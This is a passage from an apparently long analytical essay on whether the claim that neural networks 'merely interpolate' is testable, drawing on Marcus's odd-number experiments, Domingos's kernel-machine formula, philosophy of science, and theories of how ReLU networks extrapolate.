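The failure follows from how gradient descent adjusts a connection between two units. The size of each adjustment is proportional to the activity of the unit that sends the signal. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was inactive throughout training and its outgoing connections kept their arbitrary starting values. The correct value for the last output unit was also 0 in every example, so the network learned to produce 0 there whatever the input.

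A person would notice that the other nine digits are always copied and guess that the tenth should be too. The network could not generalize this way, because the training procedure adjusts the connections into each output unit without using the correct values for the other outputs. Marcus calls this "training independence". He also points out that the network's answer is not irrational. No training example had an output ending in 1, so the data gave no direct reason to expect one.

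In a further experiment, Marcus trained a network to copy every number, then to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It could not reverse odd numbers, although it had plenty of practice copying them. An input can therefore be familiar from one task and still be out of distribution for another.

### Which definition fits the result

In 1998, Marcus defined an input as inside the "training space" if each of its digits has a value that occurred in that position somewhere in the training set. If the training set contains only even binary numbers, a new even number is inside the space, and every odd number is outside it because of its final 1. He called generalising inside this space interpolation and generalising outside it extrapolation. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he described interpolation as staying within a cloud of points around the examples, and equated the training space with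 what Yoshua Bengio calls the training distribution.

These descriptions can give conflicting results. Suppose a network is trained to copy 2, 4, 8 and 16, written in binary as 00010, 00100, 01000 and 10000. The number 30, or 11110, is inside the training space because each of its digits has occurred in its position, yet it differs from every training example in three digits. The number 3, or 00011, is outside the training space but differs from 2 in only one digit. By Marcus's definition, copying 30 is interpolation and copying 3 is extrapolation, even though 3 is closer to the training data when closeness is measured by counting differing digits.

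This kind of closeness does not explain the odd-number result. Both 6 (00110) and 5 (00101) are one digit away from 4 (00100), but a network trained on all the even numbers except 6 would probably copy 6 and fail on 5.

The convex hull does not explain it either. A weighted average of binary numbers, taken digit by digit, can have a 1 in some position only if every number with a positive weight has a 1 there, and the same goes for 0. An average can therefore equal 00110 only if all the weight is on 00110, so every number missing from the training set, even or odd, is outside the hull. By this definition, the network extrapolates both when it correctly copies a 6 it has not seen and when it turns 15 into 14.

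Marcus's training space correctly separates the inputs the network gets right from those it gets wrong. So does the distribution definition, if we take the training distribution to contain only even numbers. We can apply both definitions before running the network, so this is one of the few cases where we can get a definite prediction from the critics' claim.

### Changing the network or the encoding

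The forecast does not hold for every network. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the test with five-digit binary numbers and two networks without hidden units. They trained both on all 16 even numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones, averaging the results over 100 runs. The first network had a separate weight for each input-output connection. It copied every even number but only 12% of the odd ones, presumably when its starting weights happened to give the right final digit.

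The second was a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. It applies the same small set of weights at each position, so what it learns about copying the first four digits also applies to the fifth. It copied 100% of the odd numbers. Its design includes the assumption that all positions should be treated alike. It can compute only some of the functions that the first network can, so greater flexibility does not explain its success.

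This is extrapolation by Marcus's own definition. He had already conceded in *Deep Learning* that convolution solves problems of this type, but denied that it was a general solution. A critic can also fairly say that the engineers did the extrapolating when they chose the design, but that changes the forecast from "networks fail outside the training distribution" to "networks fail there unless their design contains a suitable assumption." Using the revised forecast requires knowing which assumptions a network's design contains, which is not obvious for a large model.

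Changing how the numbers are written can also reverse the result. If each number is a single value on a line instead of a row of digits, 7 is the average of 6 and 8, so it lies inside the convex hull of the even numbers used for training. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, accepts that a simple linear network with one input unit and one output unit will copy any number after seeing a few examples, because it has little to learn beyond the weight of one connection. Mitchell and colleagues confirmed this by converting the binary digits into single values. Their linear network then copied the odd numbers almost perfectly, and they note that it would do the same for numbers of any size.

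They also kept the five digits but swapped the codes, giving the network a 1 for each 0 and a 0 for each 1. The swap leaves the distance between any two numbers unchanged, and every number that was outside the hull remains outside. The odd numbers still contain a digit value that never occurred in training. Even so, the network's average error on them fell from 0.99 to about 0.00001. The last input unit was now active in every training example, so gradient descent could adjust its connections, and the network learned to rely on it for the last digit. Mitchell and colleagues call this "a cheap hack", which works only because a single digit never varies. But it shows that a network can go from failure to success on the same numbers even though no measure of their position relative to the training data has changed.

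Marcus wrote in 1998 that what counts as inside the training space depends on the representational scheme as well as on the examples, and he repeated the point in a footnote in *The Next Decade in AI*. The scheme is easy to state for binary digits, but for a photograph or a paragraph of text, a network builds its own representations during training, and researchers can choose among many layers and measures of distance.

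Dietterich took the dependence on representation much further. According to Mitchell and colleagues, he replied to Marcus in 2018 that no method extrapolates at all, and that what looks like extrapolation is really interpolation in a representation that makes two different things look the same. They responded with the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's law of gravity in 1705 to predict the return of a comet after about 75 years, an orbit twice as long as any Newton had known. Most people would call that extrapolation, but Newton's law describes comets and planets in the same terms, so by Dietterich's definition Halley was interpolating.

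## How the claim can end up excluding nothing

If Dietterich is right that every apparent extrapolation is interpolation in some representation, no success by a network can count against the claim. A claim compatible with every possible result predicts nothing. It may still be true, as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" is true, but nobody can use it to decide which tasks to give a network.

### Popper, Lakatos and Mayo

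In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must have potential falsifiers, possible observations that would show it to be false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919 particularly impressed him. Einstein's theory and Newton's gave different figures for how much the sun bends the light of distant stars, so at least one had to be wrong. Popper thought no observation could show psychoanalysis to be false. If a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, an analyst can blame a repressed desire, and if another man dives in to save the child, the analyst can say that he has sublimated the same desire.

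A theory can also lose its potential falsifiers when its supporters respond to a failed prediction. In the early 19th century, astronomers found that Uranus was not where it seemed it should be under Newton's laws. They kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit, and calculated where that planet must be. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Popper approved of this response because the new assumption led to a prediction that could have failed. He objected to ad hoc rescues, which save a claim from a failed prediction without adding a new prediction. His example was Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries, without saying which counter-revolutionary actions had saved it or what to expect next.

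Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, thought this too strict, because scientists are often right to keep a theory that has failed a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he instead judged a series of theories, which he called a research programme. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its new predictions fail, or if its defenders only explain results after the event.

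The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a result is good evidence for a claim only if it comes from a severe test, one that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. For example, an exam that everyone passes is poor evidence that any particular student has learned the subject.

### Drawing the boundary afterwards

Suppose a critic claims that a language model succeeds only within its training distribution. If the model solves a new problem, the critic concludes that the training data must have contained something similar. If the model fails, the critic concludes that the problem lay outside the distribution. Because the critic would count either result as consistent with the claim, even many failures are no evidence for it.

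Lakatos described the same process in mathematics. Euler conjectured that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is two. A cube fits, with 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives four. One can save the conjecture by ruling that the hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron, and do the same with each new exception. Eventually the conjecture is only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. "Networks succeed within their training distribution" becomes circular in the same way if the only way to tell where the distribution ends is to see where networks succeed.

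Secrecy about training data makes this easier. Anyone can look through the training pictures of MNIST, but the companies behind the leading language models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check whether it included a given problem. Howard's 2026 remarks show both halves of the pattern. He placed Claude's compiler within the training data and had independent grounds for doing so, since existing compilers and Rust code are public. He also placed a model's sudden lapses outside the training data, but the only evidence he gave was that the lapses had occurred.

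A critic can explain a model's success by its training data and still make a testable claim. If the critic suspects contamination, meaning that test items or close copies of them were in the training data, they can predict that the model will do worse on equally hard items written after its training ended. That prediction could fail, as the search for Neptune could have. After a system that adapts while it works did well on his ARC puzzles, Chollet exempted such systems from his claim. That exemption could turn out to be either a testable revision or just a way to protect the claim from the result.

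Hill's charge that the criticism is "essentially vacuous" is therefore fair when people use the slogan in this way, but Marcus's version for binary digits isn't vacuous, because it could be refuted. Marcus named in advance the inputs on which a network should fail, and a convolutional network that copied every odd number refuted this prediction as a claim about all networks.

### A formula that fits every network

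The slogan can also become empty through a definition of interpolation so broad that every network satisfies it. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, supplied the best-known candidate in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine compares a new input x with each stored training example, using a similarity function K called the kernel, and adds up the results:

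f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_N K(x, x_N) + b.

People usually choose the kernel K beforehand, and training sets the constants a₁ to a_N and b. Domingos says this method "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction", and argues that deep networks do approximately the same.

His argument follows the training process. At each moment, every training example pushes the weights in a direction that would reduce the network's error on that example. The same push also changes the output for some other input x, to the extent that this output depends on the same weights. The kernel measures that overlap. For each weight w_j, one multiplies the sensitivity of the output for x by the sensitivity of the output for x_n, then adds up the products:

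K_t(x, x_n) = Σ_j (∂f(x)/∂w_j) · (∂f(x_n)/∂w_j).

Summing all the pushes from the start of training to its end, at time T, gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σ_n ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, x_n) · ℓ′_n(t) dt.

Here f₀ is the network's output before training, and ℓ′_n(t) is the rate at which the loss on example n changes with the network's output for that example. With a squared-error loss, ℓ′_n is proportional to the error.

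Domingos assumed infinitely small training steps on the full dataset, which nobody uses in practice. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, derived an exact version for classifiers of any finite size trained by gradient descent. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the formula to the methods developers use, such as Adam, which take larger steps on random batches of examples. Their version assumes smooth activation functions and gives the network's average output over the random batches, up to an error that shrinks with the step size.

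A common objection is that the result isn't really a kernel machine. To put the sum in the standard form, Domingos adds up the similarity between x and x_n over the whole of training and uses the total as the kernel. The weight a_n, an average of ℓ′_n, then depends on x, as does b, the output before training. Domingos acknowledges this, but it matters because if the weights may vary with the input, a single training example is enough to write any function f in this form wherever K(x, x₁) is not zero, by setting a₁(x) to f(x)/K(x, x₁) and b to zero.

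In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) call this dependence "difficult to interpret" and suggest leaving the integral as it stands. At any one moment of training, the weights do not depend on x, so the change in the network at that moment is exactly a kernel machine. This answers much of the objection, and Domingos's formula describes how each example has shaped the output.

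But it does not limit what the output can be. Take a network with one weight, f(x) = wx, starting at w = 0, and train it to return 2 when given 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the weight at time t is 1 − e^(−4t). The similarity K(x, 2) is 2x, and the error on the training example is −2e^(−4t). The formula gives

f(x) = ∫₀^∞ 2x · 2e^(−4t) dt = x.

The trained network returns a million when given a million. It is a similarity-weighted sum over a single stored example, and its output is correct however far the input is from that example, because "similarity" in this formula grows with x. The formula also applies to both networks that Mitchell and Bowers tested on odd numbers, the one that mostly failed and the one that succeeded. It holds whatever a network has learned, so no test result can contradict it.

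The kernel also need not match ordinary resemblance. Guo and colleagues point out that inputs far apart can have similar gradients, while inputs close together can have very different ones. They trained a network to separate points on a circle from points in a slightly smaller disc inside it. The 100 training points nearest to a given point in straight-line distance came from both classes, but most of the 100 nearest by the kernel at the end of training shared the point's class. Saying that the network compares a new input with similar examples is then close to saying that it treats alike the inputs it has learned to treat alike.

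Courtois and colleagues nonetheless read their experiments as support for Domingos. They gave a network the outline of a shape and trained it to fill in the inside. A simple rule can do this by going along each row of pixels, counting the edges crossed so far, and filling wherever the count is odd. The network's output overlapped 99.8% with the correct answer on ordinary test shapes, but only 51% on a much more convoluted one. They concluded that the network had relied on comparison with known examples.

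However, one small network did learn the rule on a version of the task with single rows. Its designers built it so that the right weights would carry out the rule exactly. They trained it on rows with 10 edge marks and tested it on rows with 20, where its error was about one in ten million. A larger network trained on the same rows had an error of about 1% on the 20-mark rows. A critic needs to predict this difference between the networks, and Domingos's formula does not predict it.

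Guo and colleagues add a condition that does exclude something. They expect a network to fail on an input whose gradient points in directions that the gradients of the training examples do not cover, meaning that the answer depends on adjustments training never made. In Marcus's task, when an ordinary network has no hidden units, the answers for odd numbers depend on connections that training never adjusted, so the condition predicts failure. It gives no reason to expect failure if one swaps the codes for 0 and 1 or uses a convolutional network, and the network succeeded in both cases.

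Their own evidence for larger networks is more limited. They trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on only ten printed pictures of each digit. Accuracy was higher where the gradients for the printed digits resembled those for the handwritten ones.

A description can apply to every network and still rule out some behavior. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, notes that a network with the most common activation function (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU) computes a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Freeborn writes that, taken literally, such networks "really are sophisticated curve fitters". The number of pieces is finite, so if the input is a single number, the output must follow a straight line once that number is large enough. No amount of training can therefore make an ordinary network of this type square every number,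 and a network that did so would refute the description.

### Changing the description

Even a critic who fixes the boundary in advance has to describe the data in some vocabulary, and the verdict can depend on which vocabulary they choose. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue", for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Suppose the date is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expects future emeralds to be like past ones has to choose whether to predict that those first examined from that day on will be green, or that they will be grue and therefore blue.

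A person who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial.

Marcus's even numbers, written in binary, are an example of this. The rules "copy the last digit" and "always end with 0" fit all of them equally well and give different answers only for odd numbers. His network in effect followed the second rule.

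Whether something counts as inside the training distribution also depends on how it is described. The program that Claude wrote had thousands of precedents as "a compiler" or "Rust code", but far fewer as "a C compiler in Rust". Nothing that people type into a language model is new if the category is "text", but nearly all of it is new if the category is "text written after the training ended". A critic who chooses the description after seeing the result can get either verdict, much as rewriting the odd numbers in another code changed whether they were outside the data.

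Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, such as "green", over words that they haven't, such as "grue". Critics of deep learning could similarly use only descriptions of the training data that have predicted failures before.

### "Everything is extrapolation"

LeCun's reply should meet the same standard, and in the hull sense it does exclude something. Balestriero and colleagues' claim about real pictures would have been false if most test pictures had been inside the hull, as most were in Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed coordinates. So LeCun's statement is a testable claim about the geometry of data, and its truth depends on the coordinates.

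LeCun's claim doesn't indicate how well a network performs, because a picture's position in pixel space is the same for every network. A network with random weights gets about 10% of the MNIST digits right and a trained one gets 99% right, yet both are extrapolating on the same pictures. LeCun's claim and the critics' forecast can therefore both be true.

### What "merely" adds

"Networks merely interpolate" claims that networks interpolate and that there is something better they don't do. Unless someone specifies what that better thing is, "merely" expresses disappointment but doesn't rule anything out.

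The slides for Domingos's talk *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines* show how easily the contrast can be lost. They describe deep networks as "just kernel machines with a particular kernel" and add that this is true of all models learned by gradient descent. Domingos uses "just" to reject the belief that networks discover new representations of their data. But the kernel in his formula changes as the network trains, and in the experiment with the circle it came to group points by class, which is much of what other researchers mean by learning a representation.

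Critics who say networks merely interpolate are usually contrasting them with people, as Chollet does with his engineers and their moon rocket. Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein disputed this contrast in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). They argued that brains, like large networks, fit an enormous number of adjustable connections to a dense sample of experience. In their view, that sample covers most of what a person will meet, so interpolation is enough for most of what people do, and neither brains nor networks have to find the simple rules behind the data. They leave room for deliberate reasoning but expect it to rest on the same kind of fitting. The paper argues that brains probably work this way, but it doesn't report an experiment comparing people with networks on new tasks.

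In experiments on function learning, the psychologists Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel (1997) taught people how one quantity depends on another by showing them examples from the middle of a range, then asked for predictions outside it. People came fairly close when the relationship was a straight line. They did worse on curves, which they tended to extend in too straight a line. So people do extrapolate, but with their own bias, which helps or hurts depending on the problem.

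Yousefzadeh and Mollick, who survey this literature, also report that people are less confident in their predictions when they extrapolate than when they interpolate, and that people's confidence correlates with their accuracy. A network trained on everyday objects, by contrast, may label a liver scan a truck with 100% confidence. This difference gives "merely" some content, because it is measurable and developers could remove it.

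None of these experiments settles whether people go beyond their experience in a way that networks cannot. The participants had met many straight-line relationships before the experiment, while a small network starts with none, and Chollet's engineers had studied physics. Listing what lies outside a person's "training data" is even harder than it is for a language model, especially if we count what evolution has contributed, as Hasson and his colleagues believe we should. A fair comparison would need a task that is equally new to people and networks.

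If Hasson and his colleagues are right, the contrast between networks and people is weaker, but the claim still predicts that networks will fail far from their training data. Even if brains also fail far from their data, that prediction would be useful to someone deciding whether to trust a network with an unfamiliar task.

### A loose idea as a guide to research

A defender can concede most of this and say that the slogan was never meant as a prediction. Popper allowed that untestable ideas can be useful and can become testable later. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that Copernicus's sun-centred theory at first yielded no predictions that could have falsified it.

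Lakatos argued that a research programme has a hard core of ideas that its members protect from refutation and that often has no observable consequences by itself. For example, astronomers can't predict what they will see in the night sky from Newton's laws alone. They must also make assumptions about where the planets are and how heavy they are. "Networks fit their data locally" could be a hard core in this sense, yielding predictions only when combined with assumptions about the data and the measure of distance.

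The idea has been productive, leading Marcus to the odd-number test and Webb and his colleagues to puzzles at measured distances from the training set. Patience with it may also be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that astronomers rightly kept Copernicus's theory for nearly three centuries before they could detect the slight shift it implied in the apparent positions of the nearest stars.

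A guiding idea can suggest which experiments to run, but it gives no reason to expect a particular system to fail at a particular task. Chollet's advice to readers about what never to expect from a deep learning model is a forecast, so he cannot treat the claim as only a guiding idea whenever a model does better than he predicted.

### A proxy for understanding

Freeborn thinks the two sides have been arguing about the wrong concept. They want to know whether networks understand anything, but because nobody has defined "understanding" precisely enough, they fight what Freeborn calls "proxy battles" over interpolation or memorisation. Freeborn concludes that both accounts in the 2021 dispute are probably right, because most predictions by deep networks are close to interpolation along the curved surface where natural data lies, and are also extrapolation from the convex hull of the training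 data.

That seems correct, and it explains how the argument could last so long without either side getting the facts wrong. But Freeborn's rough definitions have the kind of flaw that keeps such arguments going. A system interpolates when it makes successful new predictions inside the "envelope" of its training data, and extrapolates when it makes successful new predictions outside it. Both definitions require success, and Freeborn doesn't say where the envelope ends.

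Freeborn's proposed replacement, "systematic understanding", comes in degrees. A system has it to the extent that it can derive predictions from an internal model that tracks some property of the world without memorising it. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could forecast where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations, but Johannes Kepler understood more because he could derive the position from an ellipse. A system that memorises needs a longer description as its data grows, unlike one that has found the pattern.

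This gives researchers something to look for inside a network as well as in its scores. But the pattern has to hold up across what Freeborn calls "the relevant perturbation family", so someone has to specify which changes are relevant. Freeborn concludes that deep networks often have real but "fractured" understanding, spread over fragments that are each reliable in a limited area. Unless researchers can specify beforehand where each fragment ends, that description will fit any mixture of successes and failures.

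## What a testable version must state in advance

Marcus's forecast about odd numbers is testable because one can name the network, the training numbers, the test numbers and the expected errors before running anything. This takes more work with a larger model. To avoid redefining interpolation after seeing the result, a critic has to state in advance the model and its training data, a measure of distance from that data, a control for difficulty, the size of the expected failure, and a rival explanation that predicts a different result.

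### The model and its data

A product name doesn't identify a specific model, because the model behind it can change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of identifying prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A commercial system may also include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a right answer may not come from the network at all. A forecast should therefore specify whether the system may use tools, search, or update itself during the task. Chollet's exemption for systems that adapt while they work would be harmless if critics stated it in advance.

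Michaelov and colleagues think testing a closed model is enough to prove that some system can do a task, but not to explain why. Models with downloadable weights solve the problem of changing versions, but the weights come without a list of the training data. Critics therefore still can't check how a test item relates to that data, which is what the slogan is about. The cleanest tests use small networks that researchers train themselves on data they made, but the results are weaker evidence about large commercial models.

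### A distance chosen beforehand

*Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Dagan and colleagues, 2019) counts a test item as outside the training data if any one of its features is larger or smaller than every value that feature took in training. For Marcus's binary digits, this rule classifies items the same way as his training space. The paper assumes that networks fail outside this region because infinitely many functions agree inside it and differ beyond it, so training is very unlikely to find the right one. The same argument would predict failure between training examples, since infinitely many functions also agree on those examples and differ in the gaps, yet networks often do well there. Performance in both places depends on which functions training tends to find.

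Some definitions require the tester to choose a number. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) describes each task by a list of numbers and counts a new task as outside if it lies more than a threshold ε from every training task. Anyone who sets ε after seeing which tasks the model solved can choose a value that counts those tasks as inside.

Distance can also depend on structure. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025), Chang, Park and colleagues gave networks three symbols. A hidden table turned the first two into an intermediate symbol, and a second table turned that symbol and the third into the answer. If two opening pairs led to the same answer whenever the same third symbol followed them in training, a learner could treat the pairs as interchangeable. An unseen input is "covered" if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training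 example. An algorithm finds which inputs are covered from the training data alone, before anyone trains a network, and counts how many examples support each swap.

With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, the networks learned well-supported inputs much sooner than poorly supported ones, as the count predicted. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed near 1 in 50, the rate for guessing. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because no person or machine could have done better than guess on those items. Chang and colleagues filled the tables at random, and each test item outside the coverage needed a table entry that never occurred in training.

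Photographs and reviews have no hidden tables to analyse, so Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained a simple second classifier to tell training items from test items. Their distance score is the average probability this classifier assigns, across the test items, to an item being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can. Computing the score doesn't require running the main network, but the score can mislead. A test set containing only red cars would score high because the classifier could easily recognise it, even if the network had seen thousands of red cars in training.

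### Equal difficulty

Unfamiliar items are often harder as well, and a model may fail on them for that reason alone. Let A(d, h) be the share of items a model gets right at distance d from its training data and difficulty h. The slogan predicts that, at a given difficulty,

A(near, h) − A(far, h) ≥ δ,

where δ is a drop that the critic names in advance. If the network has learned the general rule, its accuracy should depend on difficulty only:

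A(near, h) − A(far, h) = 0.

On a graph of accuracy against distance, with difficulty held fixed, the slogan predicts a falling line and its rival a flat one.

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 200 questions close to its training data and 200 far from it.

| Invented example | Near | Far | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 171 of 180 (95%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 5 points |
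| Hard questions | 9 of 20 (45%) | 64 of 160 (40%) | 5 points |
| All questions | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 points |

In the bottom row, 35 of the 40 points that seem to support the critics strongly come from an imbalance in difficulty, since nine in ten of the near questions are easy and four in five of the far ones are hard. Among equally hard questions, the drop is only 5 points, so a critic who had forecast a drop of 30 would be wrong.

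The 5-point difference doesn't establish a small effect of distance either. With only 20 hard questions in the near set, one answer changes that accuracy by 5 points. A tester would need about 1,500 hard questions of each kind to reliably detect a real drop from 45% to 40%. The questions should also be only moderately difficult, because a model that already fails the near ones can't do worse on the far ones.

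Question difficulty is hard to grade. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that models scored 62% on multiple-choice questions in English and 48% on a set in Indian languages. The paper does not attribute the gap to language alone, since the questions may differ in difficulty, and says that doing so would take a matched, translated set. It grades each question's difficulty for a given model by the share of the other models that answer it correctly. This method is practical but risky for testing the interpolation claim, because language models learn from much the same text. A question far from one model's data is probably far from the others' too, so they will all tend to miss it. The tester will then class the question as hard and mistake a real effect of distance for difficulty.

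Grading by simpler properties doesn't fully avoid this problem. *The Shared Word* (2026) evaluated models on Dutch word puzzles and found that their accuracy correlated most strongly with how often the answer word occurs in news text (0.45, where 1 would be perfect). Common words are closer to the training data, but they are presumably also easier for people to think of, and the correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Where the task allows it, a safer test uses pairs of items that require the same steps and differ only in how familiar they are.

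### The size of the failure, and a rival

Chollet never specified how large a deviation should make a network fail, and more recent versions of the idea can be just as vague. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which studies networks that write short programs, suggests that they fit a local surface to their examples, which may stay accurate "for a short distance" past the edge. This would explain why the networks sometimes solved tasks outside the training data that had a very close neighbour inside it. But it would also explain almost any other pattern of results until someone specifies the distance.

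A forecast also needs a rival forecast that would be correct if the slogan were wrong. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a task on which the two must differ. The network sees a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and predicts the next row. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray removed the answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training signal. Changing any single cell flips the answer, so the missing pattern's nearest neighbours all have the opposite answer. A network that has learned the odd-number rule gets the missing pattern right, but Gray proves that nearest-neighbour prediction, and kernel methods in which similarity declines with distance, must get it wrong.

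Gray trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing answer. With longer training on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs recovered it. These successes refute the claim that such networks can only predict from similarity to their examples.

These results are weaker evidence against the slogan when it means that networks only work within their training distribution. The missing pattern appeared constantly among the inputs, and only its answer was hidden. The networks also had to predict several rows ahead, so a wrong value in a hidden cell caused errors in later cells that did count towards the loss. Gray calculates that one step of prediction leaves the missing answer completely undetermined, while two steps determine it. The networks inferred something the data implied,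 which is impressive, but a critic can reasonably deny that they left the training distribution.

A complete forecast could read: "This network, with these weights and no tools, will score at least 20 points lower on test sets with a distance score above 0.9 than on equally hard sets with a score below 0.6. If it has learned the rule, it will score the same on both." Either prediction could turn out false. A drop of 5 points would contradict both, and both sides would have to explain the result.

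### Straight lines far from the data

Unlike the slogan, two bodies of work predict what a network will output far from its training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Keyulu Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies networks of ReLU units. Each unit computes max(0, wx + c) for some weight w and constant c, so its output is zero on one side of a switching point and a straight line on the other.

Suppose a network has to learn x² from examples between −2 and 2. Four hidden units, with weights chosen by hand, come close:

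f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, −x − 1).

This matches x² exactly at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and between them it is never off by more than 0.25. As x increases, the last unit switches on at x = 1, and from there on the output is 3x − 2.

| x | x² | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 298 |

Beyond 2, the error is (x − 1)(x − 2), so this forecast includes the size of the failure. More units would improve the fit between −2 and 2 but would not eliminate the error beyond 2. If a larger network matched the curve perfectly up to 2 and then continued in a straight line with the slope it had there, its output beyond 2 would be 4x − 4, which is still 64 too low at x = 10.

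Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width, where counting the switching points no longer helps, and for inputs of any dimension. After training by gradient descent, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. In their experiments, the outputs of ordinary finite networks straightened out almost as soon as the inputs left the range of the training data.

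The theory also predicts that a network will be right everywhere if the true relationship is a straight line and the training data covers every direction. Xu and colleagues used this to explain why some networks can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any they trained on. When the designers build the step "take the minimum" into the network, it only has to learn a linear relationship. By contrast, *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) recounts a proof by Liu Ziyin and colleagues that networks with standard activation functions cannot continue a periodic function such as a sine wave.

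### Drifting towards a constant guess

Kang and colleagues found instead that as inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs tended to move towards a constant, which they call the optimal constant solution. This is the output that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to give the same output for every input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so for ten equally common classes it is 10% each. For a network that predicts a number and trains on squared error, it is the average answer in the training data.

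They tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, drawings of familiar objects, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews, using standard image networks and a small language model called DistilBERT. They traced the drift to the later layers. Each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs align less well with those directions, so the signal fades from layer to layer. The remaining output comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In the trained networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

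Kang and colleagues report exceptions to the pattern. When they altered digits to fool the network, its outputs moved away from the constant. Outputs also moved away from the constant when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces and used a network to predict each person's age. The predicted ages rose with the noise, perhaps because the network processed rough texture as wrinkles. The evidence is also weaker for text than for images. To make the shift in the Amazon reviews larger, they kept only misclassified reviews, so the choice of "far" items in this dataset depended on failures.

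The drift is useful where it holds. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer about a picture: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the best constant guess for the reward for naming any class is −3.5, which is below the 0 for declining. A network that drifts towards that guess should therefore decline more often, and this one did as they added noise to the pictures. A standard classifier, which never learned that declining could be the best choice, almost never declined.

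A test of the slogan can use the drift to estimate how far accuracy should fall. A network whose output has reached the constant does no better than guessing. One whose output has moved only part of the way may still rank the right answer first, so its accuracy need not fall as much as its confidence.

### Where the two predictions conflict

Suppose a network has learned x² from examples spread evenly between −2 and 2, and is then given the input 10. If it continues in a straight line at its final slope, it outputs 36. If it drifts to the average training value, it outputs 1.33. The correct value is 100, so both theories predict an error, but they differ on which direction the output moves. For classifiers, they differ on confidence. Outputs that grow along straight lines usually widen one class's lead until its predicted probability is close to 1, whereas drift towards a constant output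 lowers the network's confidence.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams moved away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit. A pixel can't be brighter than white, so a pencil sketch of a dog may be very unlike the training photographs without having larger pixel values. Kang and colleagues restrict their claim to inputs with many dimensions, which excludes the x² example, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) suggest a similar reconciliation in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Their analysis implies that the output of a very wide ReLU network in very many dimensions hardly varies until the inputs become large.

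Each theory has been tested mainly in settings where it should work. Xu and colleagues proved their result for an idealised network and ran experiments on mathematical functions and graphs. Kang's team took measurements on real data and has a partial theory, but cannot fully explain when the drift occurs. Neither group tested a large language model.

### What changes for transformers

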